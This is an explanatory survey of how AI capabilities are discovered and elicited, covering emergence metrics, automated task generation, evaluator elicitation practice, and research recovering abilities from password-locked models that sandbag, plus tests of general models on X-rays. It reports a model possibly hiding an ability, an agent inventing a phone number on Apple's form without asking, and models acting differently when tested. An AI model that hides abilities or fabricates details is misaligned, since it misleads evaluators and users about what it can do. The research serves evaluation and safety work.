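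To tell whether an ability is new, someone has to give the older model the same task in the same words. Piper had done this by chance. A week before Opus 4.7 named her as the author of the film review, Opus 4.6 had insisted that someone else wrote it. That suggests the ability was new, but one commenter on *Claude doesn't know who you are* reports that Claude models had been able to name him or her since Opus 4.5. Perhaps the ability grew gradually, and models could identify the most published writers first.

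That post reports that the later Opus 4.8 refused to guess authors much more often and, when it did guess, never named the post's author, whom Opus 4.7 had often identified. Some commenters suspect that Anthropic trained the model to hide an ability it still has. Others think the model had become worse at several things, and one of them got a correct identification from Opus 4.8 in one test and a failure in another. A refusal and a loss of ability are hard to tell apart from the model's answers alone. The later results from Desai and colleagues show that Anthropic's newer models can name authors and rarely refuse, but they do not settle what happened to Opus 4.8.

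### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

Jason Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that some abilities appear abruptly as models grow, which would prevent developers from foreseeing them by extending a trend. They collected tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones did well, and they called such abilities emergent. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that much of the suddenness comes from how researchers measure performance, because a metric that gives credit only for a perfect answer can make steady progress look like a jump.

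Suppose that a task has *n* steps, that a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that a single mistake ruins the result. Its chance of completing the task is then

*P* = *pⁿ*

Five successive models that improve steadily on single steps would get these scores:

| Model | Single step | Task of 20 steps | Task of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1% | 0.001% |
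| 2 | 85% | 4% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 90% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 95% | 36% | 8% |
| 5 | 99% | 82% | 61% |

Someone who tested only the long task would see no sign of the ability in the first three models and then a sudden jump, which they could have anticipated by measuring single steps. Real models can notice and repair their own mistakes, so their scores need not follow this formula, but testing only long tasks creates the same kind of distortion.

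Desai and colleagues supply a mild real example with two steps. They asked models to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text's prose, and which of the two had come up with its ideas:

| Model | Prose correct | Ideas correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 55% | 54% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 75% | 80% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 94% | 97% | 91% |

The combined score more than tripled, while each separate score less than doubled. The finer metric makes the rise look smoother here. But the separate scores also started close to the 50% that guessing would give, so the ability still grew from almost nothing in about two years.

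Hacking tests raise the same problem. The British government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into simulated networks, which takes a long chain of steps. On one network, Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. The gap could be much smaller than this apparent threshold suggests, because a model with a true success rate of 26% would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. The average number of steps completed would show whether progress had been gradual, but Epoch AI notes that the institute did not publish this figure for Mythos Preview.

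Schaeffer's argument is about prediction, and the jump in the long task is still real. An attacker who completes 90% of the steps has not taken over the network, so the all-or-nothing score is often the relevant one for judging danger. Developers who want warning of a jump also need to track performance on the individual steps.

The choice of prompt, like the choice of metric, can affect how performance appears to change with model size. Kojima and colleagues found that larger models were hardly better than small ones at multi-step arithmetic when given plain questions, but that scores rose steeply with size when "Let's think step by step" was added.

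### Models that invent tests for other models

Relying on curious users means that discoveries come after release and in no particular order. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, tried to automate the curiosity. One model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject", which can be a copy of itself. The system repeats four steps:

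1. Show the scientist a random sample of the tasks found so far.
2. Have it write a new family of tasks as a computer program, with instructions and a method of scoring.
3. Compare the proposal with the most similar existing tasks, and discard it if it isn't "interestingly new".
4. Give the task to the subject several times, and record a capability if it consistently succeeds or a failure if it consistently fails.

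With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 broad groups, for about ten cents per task. The subject solved a 17-clue version of a logic puzzle, a version the researchers could not find online, but it sometimes failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic scoring, although it was slightly too generous and agreement was lowest on the hardest tasks.

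One of the successes the study highlights shows the weakness. The task was to identify a solid object from its outlines, but the outlines contradict each other. The front view shows a square four units high with a triangle three units high on top, for a total of seven, while the side view gives a total height of five. GPT-4o answered that the object was a square pyramid with a height of three and a total height of five, which is impossible. The study presents this answer as surprisingly good spatial reasoning. A surprising success may be an error by the model that set or marked the task, so people need to check surprising successes first.

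The list was also far from complete, since about a fifth of the proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the scientist and GPT-4o was still the subject, the method produced 2,873 new tasks, more than twice as many as before, including unusual ones such as designing a language for creatures that communicate by echoes. The results depend heavily on which model is the scientist, and Lu and colleagues recommend using several.

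The scientist would have missed most of the discoveries above. The experiments used only text and single exchanges, so they could not have revealed abilities involving photographs or attacks on networks. To discover that a model can identify who wrote a text, the scientist would need unpublished writing by real people, which it cannot invent. It could make up ciphers and test whether the subject solves them, but only if it came up with that test.

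### Looking for new uses in real conversations

Developers can also study how people already use a model. They can't have employees read millions of private chats, so Anthropic built a system called Clio, which it described in December 2024. A model first summarizes each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. The system drops groups with too few people, and analysts see the remaining groups but not the conversations.

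Anthropic applied Clio to a million conversations with Claude. Programming was the most common use, and smaller groups included people who wanted their dreams interpreted. Clio also helped the company find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, a use that benchmarks would not have revealed.

The rule that protects privacy also prevents analysts from seeing the first person to try something, because a group of one never reaches them. Piper was one user pasting in her own drafts, so analysts would not have seen her test. Even if thousands of people had copied her, analysts could have learned from the summaries that users were asking Claude to name authors, but not whether its answers were right, because only the users knew who had written the texts.

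## How evaluators elicit capabilities from frontier models

Users often discover what a model can do after its release. Evaluators try to find dangerous abilities before release in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Before they report that such a model can't do something, they use elicitation to get its best performance. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, cites research in which elicitation improved results by the same amount as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

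### From a plain prompt to further training

The simplest test is to give the model each task once, in plain words, which sets a baseline for measuring the gain from every further technique. UK AISI asks its researchers to set such a baseline, run a pilot study, and report techniques that didn't help so that colleagues don't repeat them.

Evaluators next improve the prompt by asking the model to plan, split the task into parts or write out its reasoning. They may also add worked examples. Adding just the sentence "Let's think step by step" greatly improved GPT-3's arithmetic. Many recent models reason at length without being asked, so evaluators now have to choose and record how much reasoning the settings allow.

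A model that only writes text can't run a program to see whether it works. A scaffold, which is software that lets a model act in steps, makes this possible through a simple loop:

1. Show the model the task and a record of what has happened so far.
2. Let it choose an action, such as a command to run on a computer.
3. Carry out the action and add the result to the record.
4. Repeat until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget.

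Elicitation guidelines from METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models, call for at least a command line, room for written reasoning and a way to manage tasks whose record outgrows what the model can take in at once. When METR tested OpenAI's o1 models, small changes to the scaffold improved performance substantially. Many of the remaining failures also looked fixable, so METR could not confidently set an upper limit on the models' abilities. According to *Frontier Lag*, METR found that performance on some tasks of this kind varied much more between elicitation methods than between versions of a model.

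Evaluators can also allow more attempts. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

A model that has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts. Someone then has to pick out the right answer, which is easy if it is a program that can be checked with tests, and harder if it is an essay.

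Evaluators can also let a single attempt run for longer, measuring its length in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. On a set of cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that success rates rose steadily with the token budget. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took up to 50 million. The newest models scored even higher with over 100 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that success on two software benchmarks rose by about 25% when the budget went from one million to ten million tokens, and that a larger budget raised scores by about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of academic questions.

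AISI plots these gains against budget on a scale where each step is ten times the last, so a steady rise means that each further gain of the same size takes ten times the budget. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens in every period it examined. It estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computing power needs about 25 times as much computing during use to catch up. An evaluator with a small budget can therefore badly underestimate a model, but a huge budget won't make a weak model equal to a strong one at every task.

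Fine-tuning alters the model most because it changes the weights. A small amount can stop a model from refusing test questions or teach it the format of a tool. It is most relevant when outsiders could also fine-tune the model, for instance because the developer has published the weights or someone has stolen them. But a large amount of training can teach new skills, and the score is then weak evidence of what the original model could do.

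### Which failures to correct

Nobody has time to try every technique on every task. METR suggests doing some basic elicitation first, then reading the records of failed attempts and sorting the failures by how easily someone could fix them:

| Kind of failure | Example | What evaluators do in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the instructions, or the model gives up with most of its budget left | Fix the problem and run the task again, or count it as a success |
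| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Fix it, or accept it after a reasonable effort to fix it on practice tasks |
| Real | The model reasons incorrectly about a difficult technical concept | Accept it, after a good-faith effort on practice tasks |

Evaluators develop fixes on practice tasks that are separate from the final test. They continue until they have addressed every major type of failure, or the five most important if new types keep appearing. A much higher score on the practice tasks than on the final test suggests that the fixes work only on the practice tasks.

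METR's method counts some failed attempts as successes to estimate what the model could do after moderate further work by someone else. The distinction between the categories is still partly a judgement, because a "real" failure may come from a scaffold that is too simple and that nobody has yet improved. METR based the categories on its experience, called them informed guesses, and had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method.

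A few misclassified failures can change the result considerably. In a companion protocol, METR (2024) groups tasks into levels by how long they take a person, with each level covering tasks four times as long as the one before. It adds up the model's success rates on all levels to get a total *L*, and converts that into a time in hours:

*H* = 4*ᴸ* / 60

In one of METR's examples, a model succeeds on 100% of the tasks that take one to four minutes. Its success rate falls to 94%, 80% and 50% on progressively longer tasks, and to 10% on those that take 4 to 16 hours. These rates give *L* = 3.34 and *H* = 1.7 hours. If the model had failed half of the longest tasks because of a bug, fixing it would raise the last rate from 10% to 60% and *H* to 3.4 hours, so one unnoticed bug would have halved the model's measured ability.

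### Why a test gives a lower bound

A genuine success shows that a model can do a task under some conditions, but a failure shows only that it did not succeed under the conditions the evaluators tried. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) defines a model as having a capability if at least one reasonable prompt brings it out. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't itself supply the capability. For example, it can ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it can't include a French dictionary. This definition makes it hard to show that a capability is absent, because nobody can try every reasonable prompt.

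Chance adds to the problem. Suppose that a model succeeds at a task once in 100 attempts on average. The probability that it fails 50 times in a row is

0.99⁵⁰ = 0.61

An evaluator who makes 50 attempts will therefore usually see nothing. If users then make 1,000 attempts, about ten will succeed.

Fifty failures do rule out high success rates. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which 50 straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

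(1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058

The evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 5.8%. Getting the limit below 1% takes 299 failures in a row, and getting it below 0.1% takes 2,995.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but they often aren't. Suppose only one wording in 20 works for this task, and the model succeeds 20% of the time with a wording that works. Its average success rate over all wordings is again 1%. If the evaluator draws a new wording at random for each attempt, the chance of seeing 50 failures is 61%, as before. If the evaluator picks one wording at random and uses it 50 times, the chance is 95%, because that wording will probably be one that never works. The limit of 5.8% then applies only to that wording. A fault in the scaffold can also make all 50 attempts fail, however able the model is.

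METR reports that an agent's success can vary a lot between runs, even with the same prompt and the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's answers. It says evaluators who need 95% confidence that a model is below some threshold should repeat the tasks until the whole confidence interval lies below it, or treat the model as above it. Evaluators who stop as soon as the result looks safe will sometimes be misled by chance, so METR also requires a statistical correction for early stopping.

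A test can also fail to find a model's limit because its tasks are too easy. The longest tasks in AISI's set of narrow cybersecurity tests take up to 12 hours. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on them almost every time, even with a budget of only 2.5 million tokens. These results show that the models can handle tasks of that length, but not how long a task would have to be before they began to fail.

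Scores can also be too high. The model may have seen the answers during training, or the scoring program may accept wrong answers, so a score is a lower bound on ability only if the successes are genuine.

### Testing elicitation on planted abilities

When elicitation fails to reveal an ability, evaluators usually can't tell whether the model lacks it or the method missed it. A model might also hold back on purpose. To test their methods, researchers plant an ability whose presence they can confirm, then try to recover it as if they knew nothing about it.

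Greenblatt and colleagues made password-locked models by training a fairly strong model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For programming tasks, they trained a model with seven billion weights to imitate the poor answers of one with a billion. Without the password, the larger model appeared to be bad at programming. The team used its score with the password to measure how much ability there was to recover.

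The team then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password. On tasks that require a long answer, such as writing a program, one good example was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. A single solved problem can't teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from.

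Training on one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others. Some of this transfer occurred even when the team had locked each area with its own password.

The quality of the examples mattered more. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model did better than that model but often stayed far below its own hidden ability, however many examples it received. This is a problem for evaluators who want to measure abilities beyond those of any available teacher. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude, and they think their result weakens the conclusions of such tests.

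If evaluators have no good examples but can recognize a correct answer, they can use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training reinforces the successful ones. This usually recovered the hidden programming ability. It worked poorly on mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak model, because the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce.

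In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues compared several ways of eliciting abilities they had planted in models and hidden behind a password. They also made some abilities harder to elicit with circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal activations when the password is missing. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), both prompting and fine-tuning could reveal hidden abilities, but activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's activations, failed. When the hidden ability was writing programs, only fine-tuning worked.

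### Changing the activations directly

Le and colleagues suspected that steering had failed because of how researchers applied it. Their method changes a layer's activations, *h*, along one direction, *v*. They find this direction by subtracting a locked model's average activations without the password from its average activations with it, and scaling the result to length 1. They then replace the activations' position along that direction with a target value, *t*:

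*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *tv*

The first subtraction removes the model's original position, and the last term sets it to *t*, the average position when the password is present.

In one small model, the locked state was at −28 and the unlocked state at +68. Accuracy stayed low until the position reached about +31, then rose sharply. Adding 40 to the locked position would bring it only to +12 and change almost nothing. Setting the position to 0 would also leave it below the threshold, and in tests this recovered little of the hidden ability. Setting it to +68 put the model well past the threshold.

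The team tested the method on science questions with 11 password-locked models, which had between 1.5 and 32 billion weights. They measured the share of the hidden performance that it recovered:

recovery = (accuracy after the change − locked accuracy) / (accuracy with the password − locked accuracy)

Depending on the model, the method recovered 94% to 101%, while fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. Changing the activations along a random direction recovered almost nothing. The method also recovered 94% and 99% on two of the locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, but only 44% on a third.

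Results were less consistent elsewhere. On programming tasks, the method recovered 92% to 105% of the hidden performance in three models specialized in code but 39% in a general one. On the released model with the harder lock, it seemed to recover 89% when the team checked only which answer letter the model favoured. When the model wrote freely, its text was often incoherent, and only 35% of the hidden performance came back in usable form. Evaluators who relied on the multiple-choice score alone would have overestimated the method.

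Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, looked for groups of attention heads whose activity rises and falls together. Attention heads are components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Heads were less closely connected to the others in their group when a model was told to answer wrongly than when the same model was told to answer correctly. Switching off the heads that had lost the most connections raised the suppressed scores in all four models tested, and by more than switching off random heads did on average. When the models were told to answer correctly, switching off the selected heads lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points.

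A second version of the method learns an adjustment to the selected heads from correct examples. The team compared it with simpler techniques on two password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had made. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Method | Mistral, base version | Mistral, instruction-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 |
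| Starting the model's answer for it | 57.0 | 50.3 |
| Learned adjustment to selected heads | 52.3 | 51.6 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 |

The learned adjustment did far better than fine-tuning, but putting five examples in the prompt worked about as well or better and required no access to the model's internals. Prompting isn't reliable either. Among the models told to answer wrongly, five examples raised Qwen3-32B's score on a general-knowledge test from 27% to 73% but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%.

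The poor result for fine-tuning conflicts with its near-complete success in the study by Le and colleagues. The choice of training examples may explain much of the difference. Niyigaba and colleagues took their examples from the general-knowledge test, whereas Hofstätter and colleagues had locked their models on questions about hazardous knowledge. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that fine-tuning on subjects other than the locked ones wasn't very effective, and that multiple-choice questions took hundreds of examples. The poor result is therefore only weak evidence against fine-tuning with enough examples from the right subject.

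### How far planted abilities resemble natural ones

A password lock may be unusually easy to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues give three reasons:

- The model can follow a simple rule about the password, whereas a natural ability may depend on the context in much more complicated ways.
- The locked model learned to imitate weak but genuine attempts, which gives reinforcement learning something to build on. A real model might never make a useful attempt.
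- The team had trained the strong answers into the model on purpose, so they may lie closer to the surface than an ability the model picked up by accident.

Training a lock into a finished model may change it only superficially. To test this worry, researchers built very small models, with 18 million weights, that learned the lock from the start. Unlocking the hidden ability in these models took two to four times as many examples but eventually succeeded. The models' task was to apply a series of simple functions to four digits, which is far simpler than what frontier models can do.

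The activation method depends even more on the planted lock. Le and colleagues needed recordings of the unlocked model to find the direction and the target. Two to five pairs of recordings were enough, but an evaluator who suspects a naturally hidden ability has no password for making them. In a test on hazardous knowledge, the method recovered only about 28% of the hidden performance when the recordings were made without the password. A direction worked across subjects but usually failed on abilities hidden by a different kind of training or by a prompt. The team has not tested the method on any naturally hidden ability.

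Failures to elicit planted abilities are therefore more informative than successes. Evaluators have good reason not to rely solely on a method that can't undo a simple lock, but a method that can may still miss an ability that is rare, depends on an unusual prompt or needs a tool that nobody has supplied.

### Weak tests in academic papers

Many academic studies of language models use little elicitation and don't describe it. *Frontier Lag* searched a scholarly database for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 that test language models in medicine, law, education, programming and other fields. A language model extracted the details, and two people checked a sample.

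The audit compared the models in each paper with the best one available at the time, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The best model in the median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year.

The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18% of the papers with readable full text reported when the tests took place. For the others, the audit assumed a test date 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a test date and used a model with a known score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The gap stayed above zero under every assumption about the delay between testing and publication.

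Unreported settings are a more direct problem for elicitation. Among papers whose full text was available to the audit, 21% of those on models with a reasoning mode reported whether it was on, and only 5.6% of those on models that can use tools reported whether the model had any. Only 1.2% reported every setting that applied to the model they tested. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the model tested, so a reader could easily mistake a weak result from an old model with no tools for a limit of the technology.

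The audit gives an example that starts with a score of 80.8% on a software benchmark and multiplies the estimated losses from nine downgrades, such as a simpler scaffold, no tools and less reasoning, to reach 9.9%. But several of the comparisons behind the example also switch to an older model, and most of the other steps are estimates, so it doesn't measure how much poor elicitation lowers scores.

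The audit did not repeat any of the studies with better models or settings, so it can't show how many of their conclusions would change. It also tested its prediction that papers with negative conclusions used weaker models than papers with positive ones, and found no clear difference. The evidence supports a complaint about missing information more than a claim that weak elicitation has made academics too pessimistic.

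### Giving an agent one large real task

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) proposes another way to look for the upper limit of an agent's capabilities. Benchmarks contain many tasks, which keeps the budget for each one small, and an agent may fail for incidental reasons, such as a CAPTCHA. In an open-world evaluation, researchers give an agent one or a few long tasks, usually in the real world. They help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested and read the record of what it did.

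In the first experiment, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent built a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later.

People had to step in five times. Four were due to Apple's rules or a software crash, and the fifth was the agent's own fault, because it had lost track of login details the team had given it. According to the records, the agent also invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. Someone who saw only a pass mark would not have known about the invented number or about a sound switch in the finished app that does nothing.

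The experiment cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that went on building and submitting the app. The rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied. Without being told to, the agent found a cheaper way to check, which cut the cost from $35 to $3 an hour. Someone with a $100 budget might have concluded that the task was too expensive for an agent, even though building and submitting the app cost only $25.

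A single success doesn't show how often an agent would succeed, and results can differ more between runs than between models. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend using such tests to find out what is possible, not to rank models. They told the agent it was being evaluated. A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, but an agent that publishes an app during one has still shown that it is able to publish an app.

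Developers need harder tests as their models outgrow the old ones. Kapoor and colleagues quote the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's published report on the model, which states that the model "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations". Once a model gets nearly everything right on a benchmark, better elicitation can barely raise its score.

### Commitments and rules

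Greenblatt and colleagues note that by 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published plans to use fine-tuning when testing their models for dangerous capabilities. The plans appear in the companies' safety frameworks, which describe the abilities they will test for and the precautions they will take. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for developers that sign it to use elicitation that is at least state of the art. It calls for them to match what likely misusers could get out of a model and to test the model with tools like those it will have in actual use.

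How much elicitation an evaluation needs therefore depends on who might misuse the model. UK AISI distinguishes malicious users by their technical skill, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. An amateur using a chat window may never try anything beyond a plain prompt, while a well-funded group could build a scaffold and pay for thousands of attempts.

METR asks evaluators to declare at the end of an evaluation that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. It also asks them to allow a safety margin for abilities that further work might reveal. Both are predictions, and METR recommends checking them later by having another team try to raise the score and comparing the model's projected and actual performance.

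## Medical and frontier methods compared

Medical-imaging researchers and evaluators of frontier models both test trained models for abilities outside the models' stated purpose, but they mostly use different methods. The table lists what each method requires and what its results can show.

| Method | What someone must name first | Labels and access | A positive result shows | A negative result shows |
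|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training | An attribute, such as sex | Many labelled inputs, but no existing model | The inputs contain information that predicts the attribute | One network did not learn it from one set of examples |
| Probing | An attribute | Labelled inputs and the model's internal features | The features hold the information | This type of probe did not find it |
| Ablation | A part or property of the input | Labelled inputs that researchers can alter, and often retraining | The prediction got worse without that part, or the altered inputs confused the network | The prediction does not need that part, though the network may have used it |
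| Saliency maps | An output to explain | The network's gradients, but no labels | The output is sensitive to the marked pixels | Very little, since a diffuse signal also leaves no pattern |
| Removal of encoded information | An attribute and a task | Labels for both, and the internal features | The task suffers without the information, or without something removed along with it | The task can do without it, though the original model may have used it |
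| Elicitation | A task and a way to score it | Often only the ability to send prompts; fine-tuning needs more | The model can do the task under those conditions | It did not do the task under those conditions |

None of these methods can search for an ability that nobody has thought of. Even a saliency map, which needs no labels, requires someone to choose which output to explain. The discoveries described earlier therefore began with a suspicion, a user's curiosity or an existing test.

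A research group that trains its own X-ray network can freeze, probe and retrain it. Most people who test a closed frontier model can only send it prompts, but those prompts can be about anything.

Probing also tends to produce false positives, while elicitation tends to produce false negatives. A good probe seldom misses information that the model's final layer uses, but it detects plenty that the model ignores. If the scoring is sound, elicitation seldom indicates an ability that the model lacks, but it can easily miss one that the model has.

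The result a developer hopes for is usually negative, such as that a disease model ignores race or that a frontier model can't help with a cyberattack. Elicitation gives only weak evidence for such claims. A probe could sometimes help, because a model's features may separate right answers from wrong ones even when its written answers do not.

### Asking general models for a patient's sex

Two studies used a very simple form of elicitation on a question that other researchers had already answered by direct training. Güler, Grieb and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Stability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, showed four general models X-rays of 65 broken hands and asked for the type of fracture and the patient's age and sex. Two months later, Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Hand and Wrist Radiography*, asked five models similar questions about 50 broken wrists.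 Each model saw each case five times, each time in a new chat.

| Model | Fractures identified | Sex correct | Average age error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hands** (always answering "male": 69.2%) | | | |
| GPT-5 Pro | 64.3% | 62.8% | 13.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.9% | 48.9% | 16.0 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 38.5% | 49.2% | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.8% | 49.2% | 18.3 |
| **Wrists** (always answering "male": 56.0%) | | | |
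| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.6% | 64.4% | 14.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.2% | 54.0% | 13.0 |
| ChatGPT 5.3 | 72.0% | 57.6% | 19.4 |
| ERNIE 5.0 | 46.0% | 43.6% | 20.8 |
| Grok 4.1 | 39.6% | 53.2% | 19.8 |

On the hands, every model did worse at naming the sex than someone who always answered "male". On the wrists, only Gemini and ChatGPT did better, and even Gemini's lead is uncertain. The published 95% confidence interval for Gemini, 58.3% to 70.1%, treats its 250 answers as independent, but they concern only 50 patients. Fifty independent answers would give an interval of about 51% to 76%, which includes the 56% baseline. The wrist paper reports in its results section that Gemini meaningfully exceeded the baseline, but in its discussion that no model did.

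Networks trained for the task do far better. In *Beyond Human Perception*, Yune, Lee and colleagues (2018) fine-tuned a network that had learned from everyday photographs on 7,251 labelled hand X-rays. It then identified sex correctly in 95.9% of 1,531 new X-rays. Two radiologists scored 58% and 46% on 50 images that the network had classified correctly with full confidence. They then studied other X-rays labelled by sex, with heat maps of the areas that mattered to the network, but found no consistent pattern. When they tried the same 50 images again, they scored 58% and 42%. Çatak, Ocak and Çolak (2026), in *A two-stage deep learning approach for forensic age and sex determination*, reported 94% accuracy on 200 hand X-rays from a dataset of people up to 19 years old.

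The general models were tested on different X-rays, though. The median age in Yune and colleagues' data was 12, and the adults' X-rays were all normal, while the 2026 studies used only X-rays of broken bones. A fracture or a compressed web image might hide some of the signal, but probably not all of it, since the trained network's accuracy did not differ significantly between age groups. Yune and colleagues also cite an earlier study that reached 91% in adults from eight measurements of the hand and wrist bones. Running a trained network on the 115 fracture cases would show how much information they contain.

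Güler and colleagues conclude from the wrist results that current models "do not encode sufficient bone morphology or density information" to infer such traits. But they measured only what the models wrote in reply to one plain prompt, through the ordinary web interface, with no worked examples and no request to reason. They acknowledge that other prompts might give different results. The models' image features could lack the information, or they could contain it in a form that doesn't reach the written answer. Only a probe on those features could distinguish these possibilities, and outsiders can't fit one to a closed model.

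A forced choice between "male" and "female" can also hide a real signal. Suppose a model's internal scores for men and women follow bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart, which gives an AUC of 0.76. With the threshold halfway between the centres, the model would classify 69% of patients correctly. With the threshold two standard deviations lower, the model would label nearly everybody male and classify only 59% correctly in a group like the one in the wrist study. The AUC would be the same in both cases, because moving the threshold does not change how the scores rank patients. The web interfaces gave no scores, so the team could not calculate an AUC.

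Claude Opus 4.6 identified the patient's sex correctly only 54% of the time, but its five answers for each patient agreed far more often than chance would produce (a kappa of 0.66). It was evidently responding to something in the images that had little to do with sex. A majority vote over more attempts would not correct these errors. Grok's and ERNIE's answers agreed across runs barely more often than chance, with kappas of 0.03 and 0.04.

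### Do wrong answers rule out a shortcut?

In the hand study, Güler and colleagues treat the models' poor answers about age and sex as a "negative control". They argue that because the models cannot reliably infer these traits, the models do not depend on them to detect fractures.

Information that a model lacks cannot influence its diagnosis, but the argument fails because wrong answers do not show that the information is missing. A model can encode information that it does not output. The effusion network is the clearest example, since its features encode race although it cannot output a patient's race at all.

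The study's results are compatible with a large effect of sex on fracture detection. With its 45 male and 20 female patients, a model that found 70% of the men's fractures and 50% of the women's would score 64% overall, almost exactly what GPT-5 Pro scored. Comparing the detection rates for men and women would be a more direct test than asking the models to name the sex. But with so few patients, even a gap of 20 percentage points would be only about 1.5 times its standard error, so the comparison could easily fail to detect it.

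Every patient in the study had a fracture, so the study could not reveal another kind of shortcut. If a model tended to report a fracture whenever the patient looked old, this would only raise its score. The same shortcut would cause false positives in patients with sore but unbroken hands, but the study included no such patients.

Güler and colleagues also write that the models' success at inferring demographic traits did not correlate with their success at finding fractures, but their own figures for age suggest that it did. The four models rank in the same order on both tasks, which had a 1 in 24 probability of happening by chance. In the wrist study, the two models that found the most fractures also had the smallest age errors. These results don't show that any of the models uses age to find fractures, since a better model may be better at both tasks, but they do remove one of the arguments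 for independence.

The conclusion could still be right. In chest X-rays, Kim and colleagues found that features encoded sex very strongly and that removing that information barely worsened the diagnoses. Someone could repeat this test on the image features of an open general model, using X-rays with and without fractures.

### When further training reveals an ability and when it teaches one

If someone fine-tuned Gemini on thousands of labelled hand X-rays and it then identified the person's sex correctly 95% of the time, it would be hard to say whether the model had this ability before fine-tuning. Before Yune and colleagues trained their network on hand X-rays, it had learned only from everyday photographs, and few people would say it could already tell a man's hand from a woman's.

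The number of weights a method trains is a rough measure of how much of a result comes from the method rather than the original model. A linear probe trains relatively few weights of its own and leaves the model unchanged, while full fine-tuning can alter every weight in the model. But a probe with enough training data can learn a rule the original model never had, and fine-tuning on a single example may change millions of weights and still teach the model very little.

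The amount of information in the training labels is a better guide. A set of *n* yes-or-no labels can distinguish at most

2ⁿ

different rules. Ten labels can single out one rule from at most 1,024. If ten labels are enough to produce an accurate classifier, the model's features must already have narrowed the choice to roughly that many. The sentiment probe that needed 11 labelled sentences to match an earlier network was therefore mostly revealing something. With 7,251 labels, the limit is so loose that training could have supplied most of the skill.

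Written examples carry more information than yes-or-no labels, so the same calculation doesn't apply to them directly. But the single programs that unlocked password-locked models also contained far too little information to teach programming.

Another approach is to apply the same method to a model whose abilities are already known. Networks with random weights have learned nothing, so a probe's success on them shows how much the probe and the raw image contribute. Password-locked models have an ability that researchers planted, so a failure on them shows what an elicitation method misses. The two checks catch opposite errors:

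| | The method finds the ability | The method finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Model known to lack the ability | False alarm, because the method taught it | Correct |
| Model known to have the ability | Correct | Miss |

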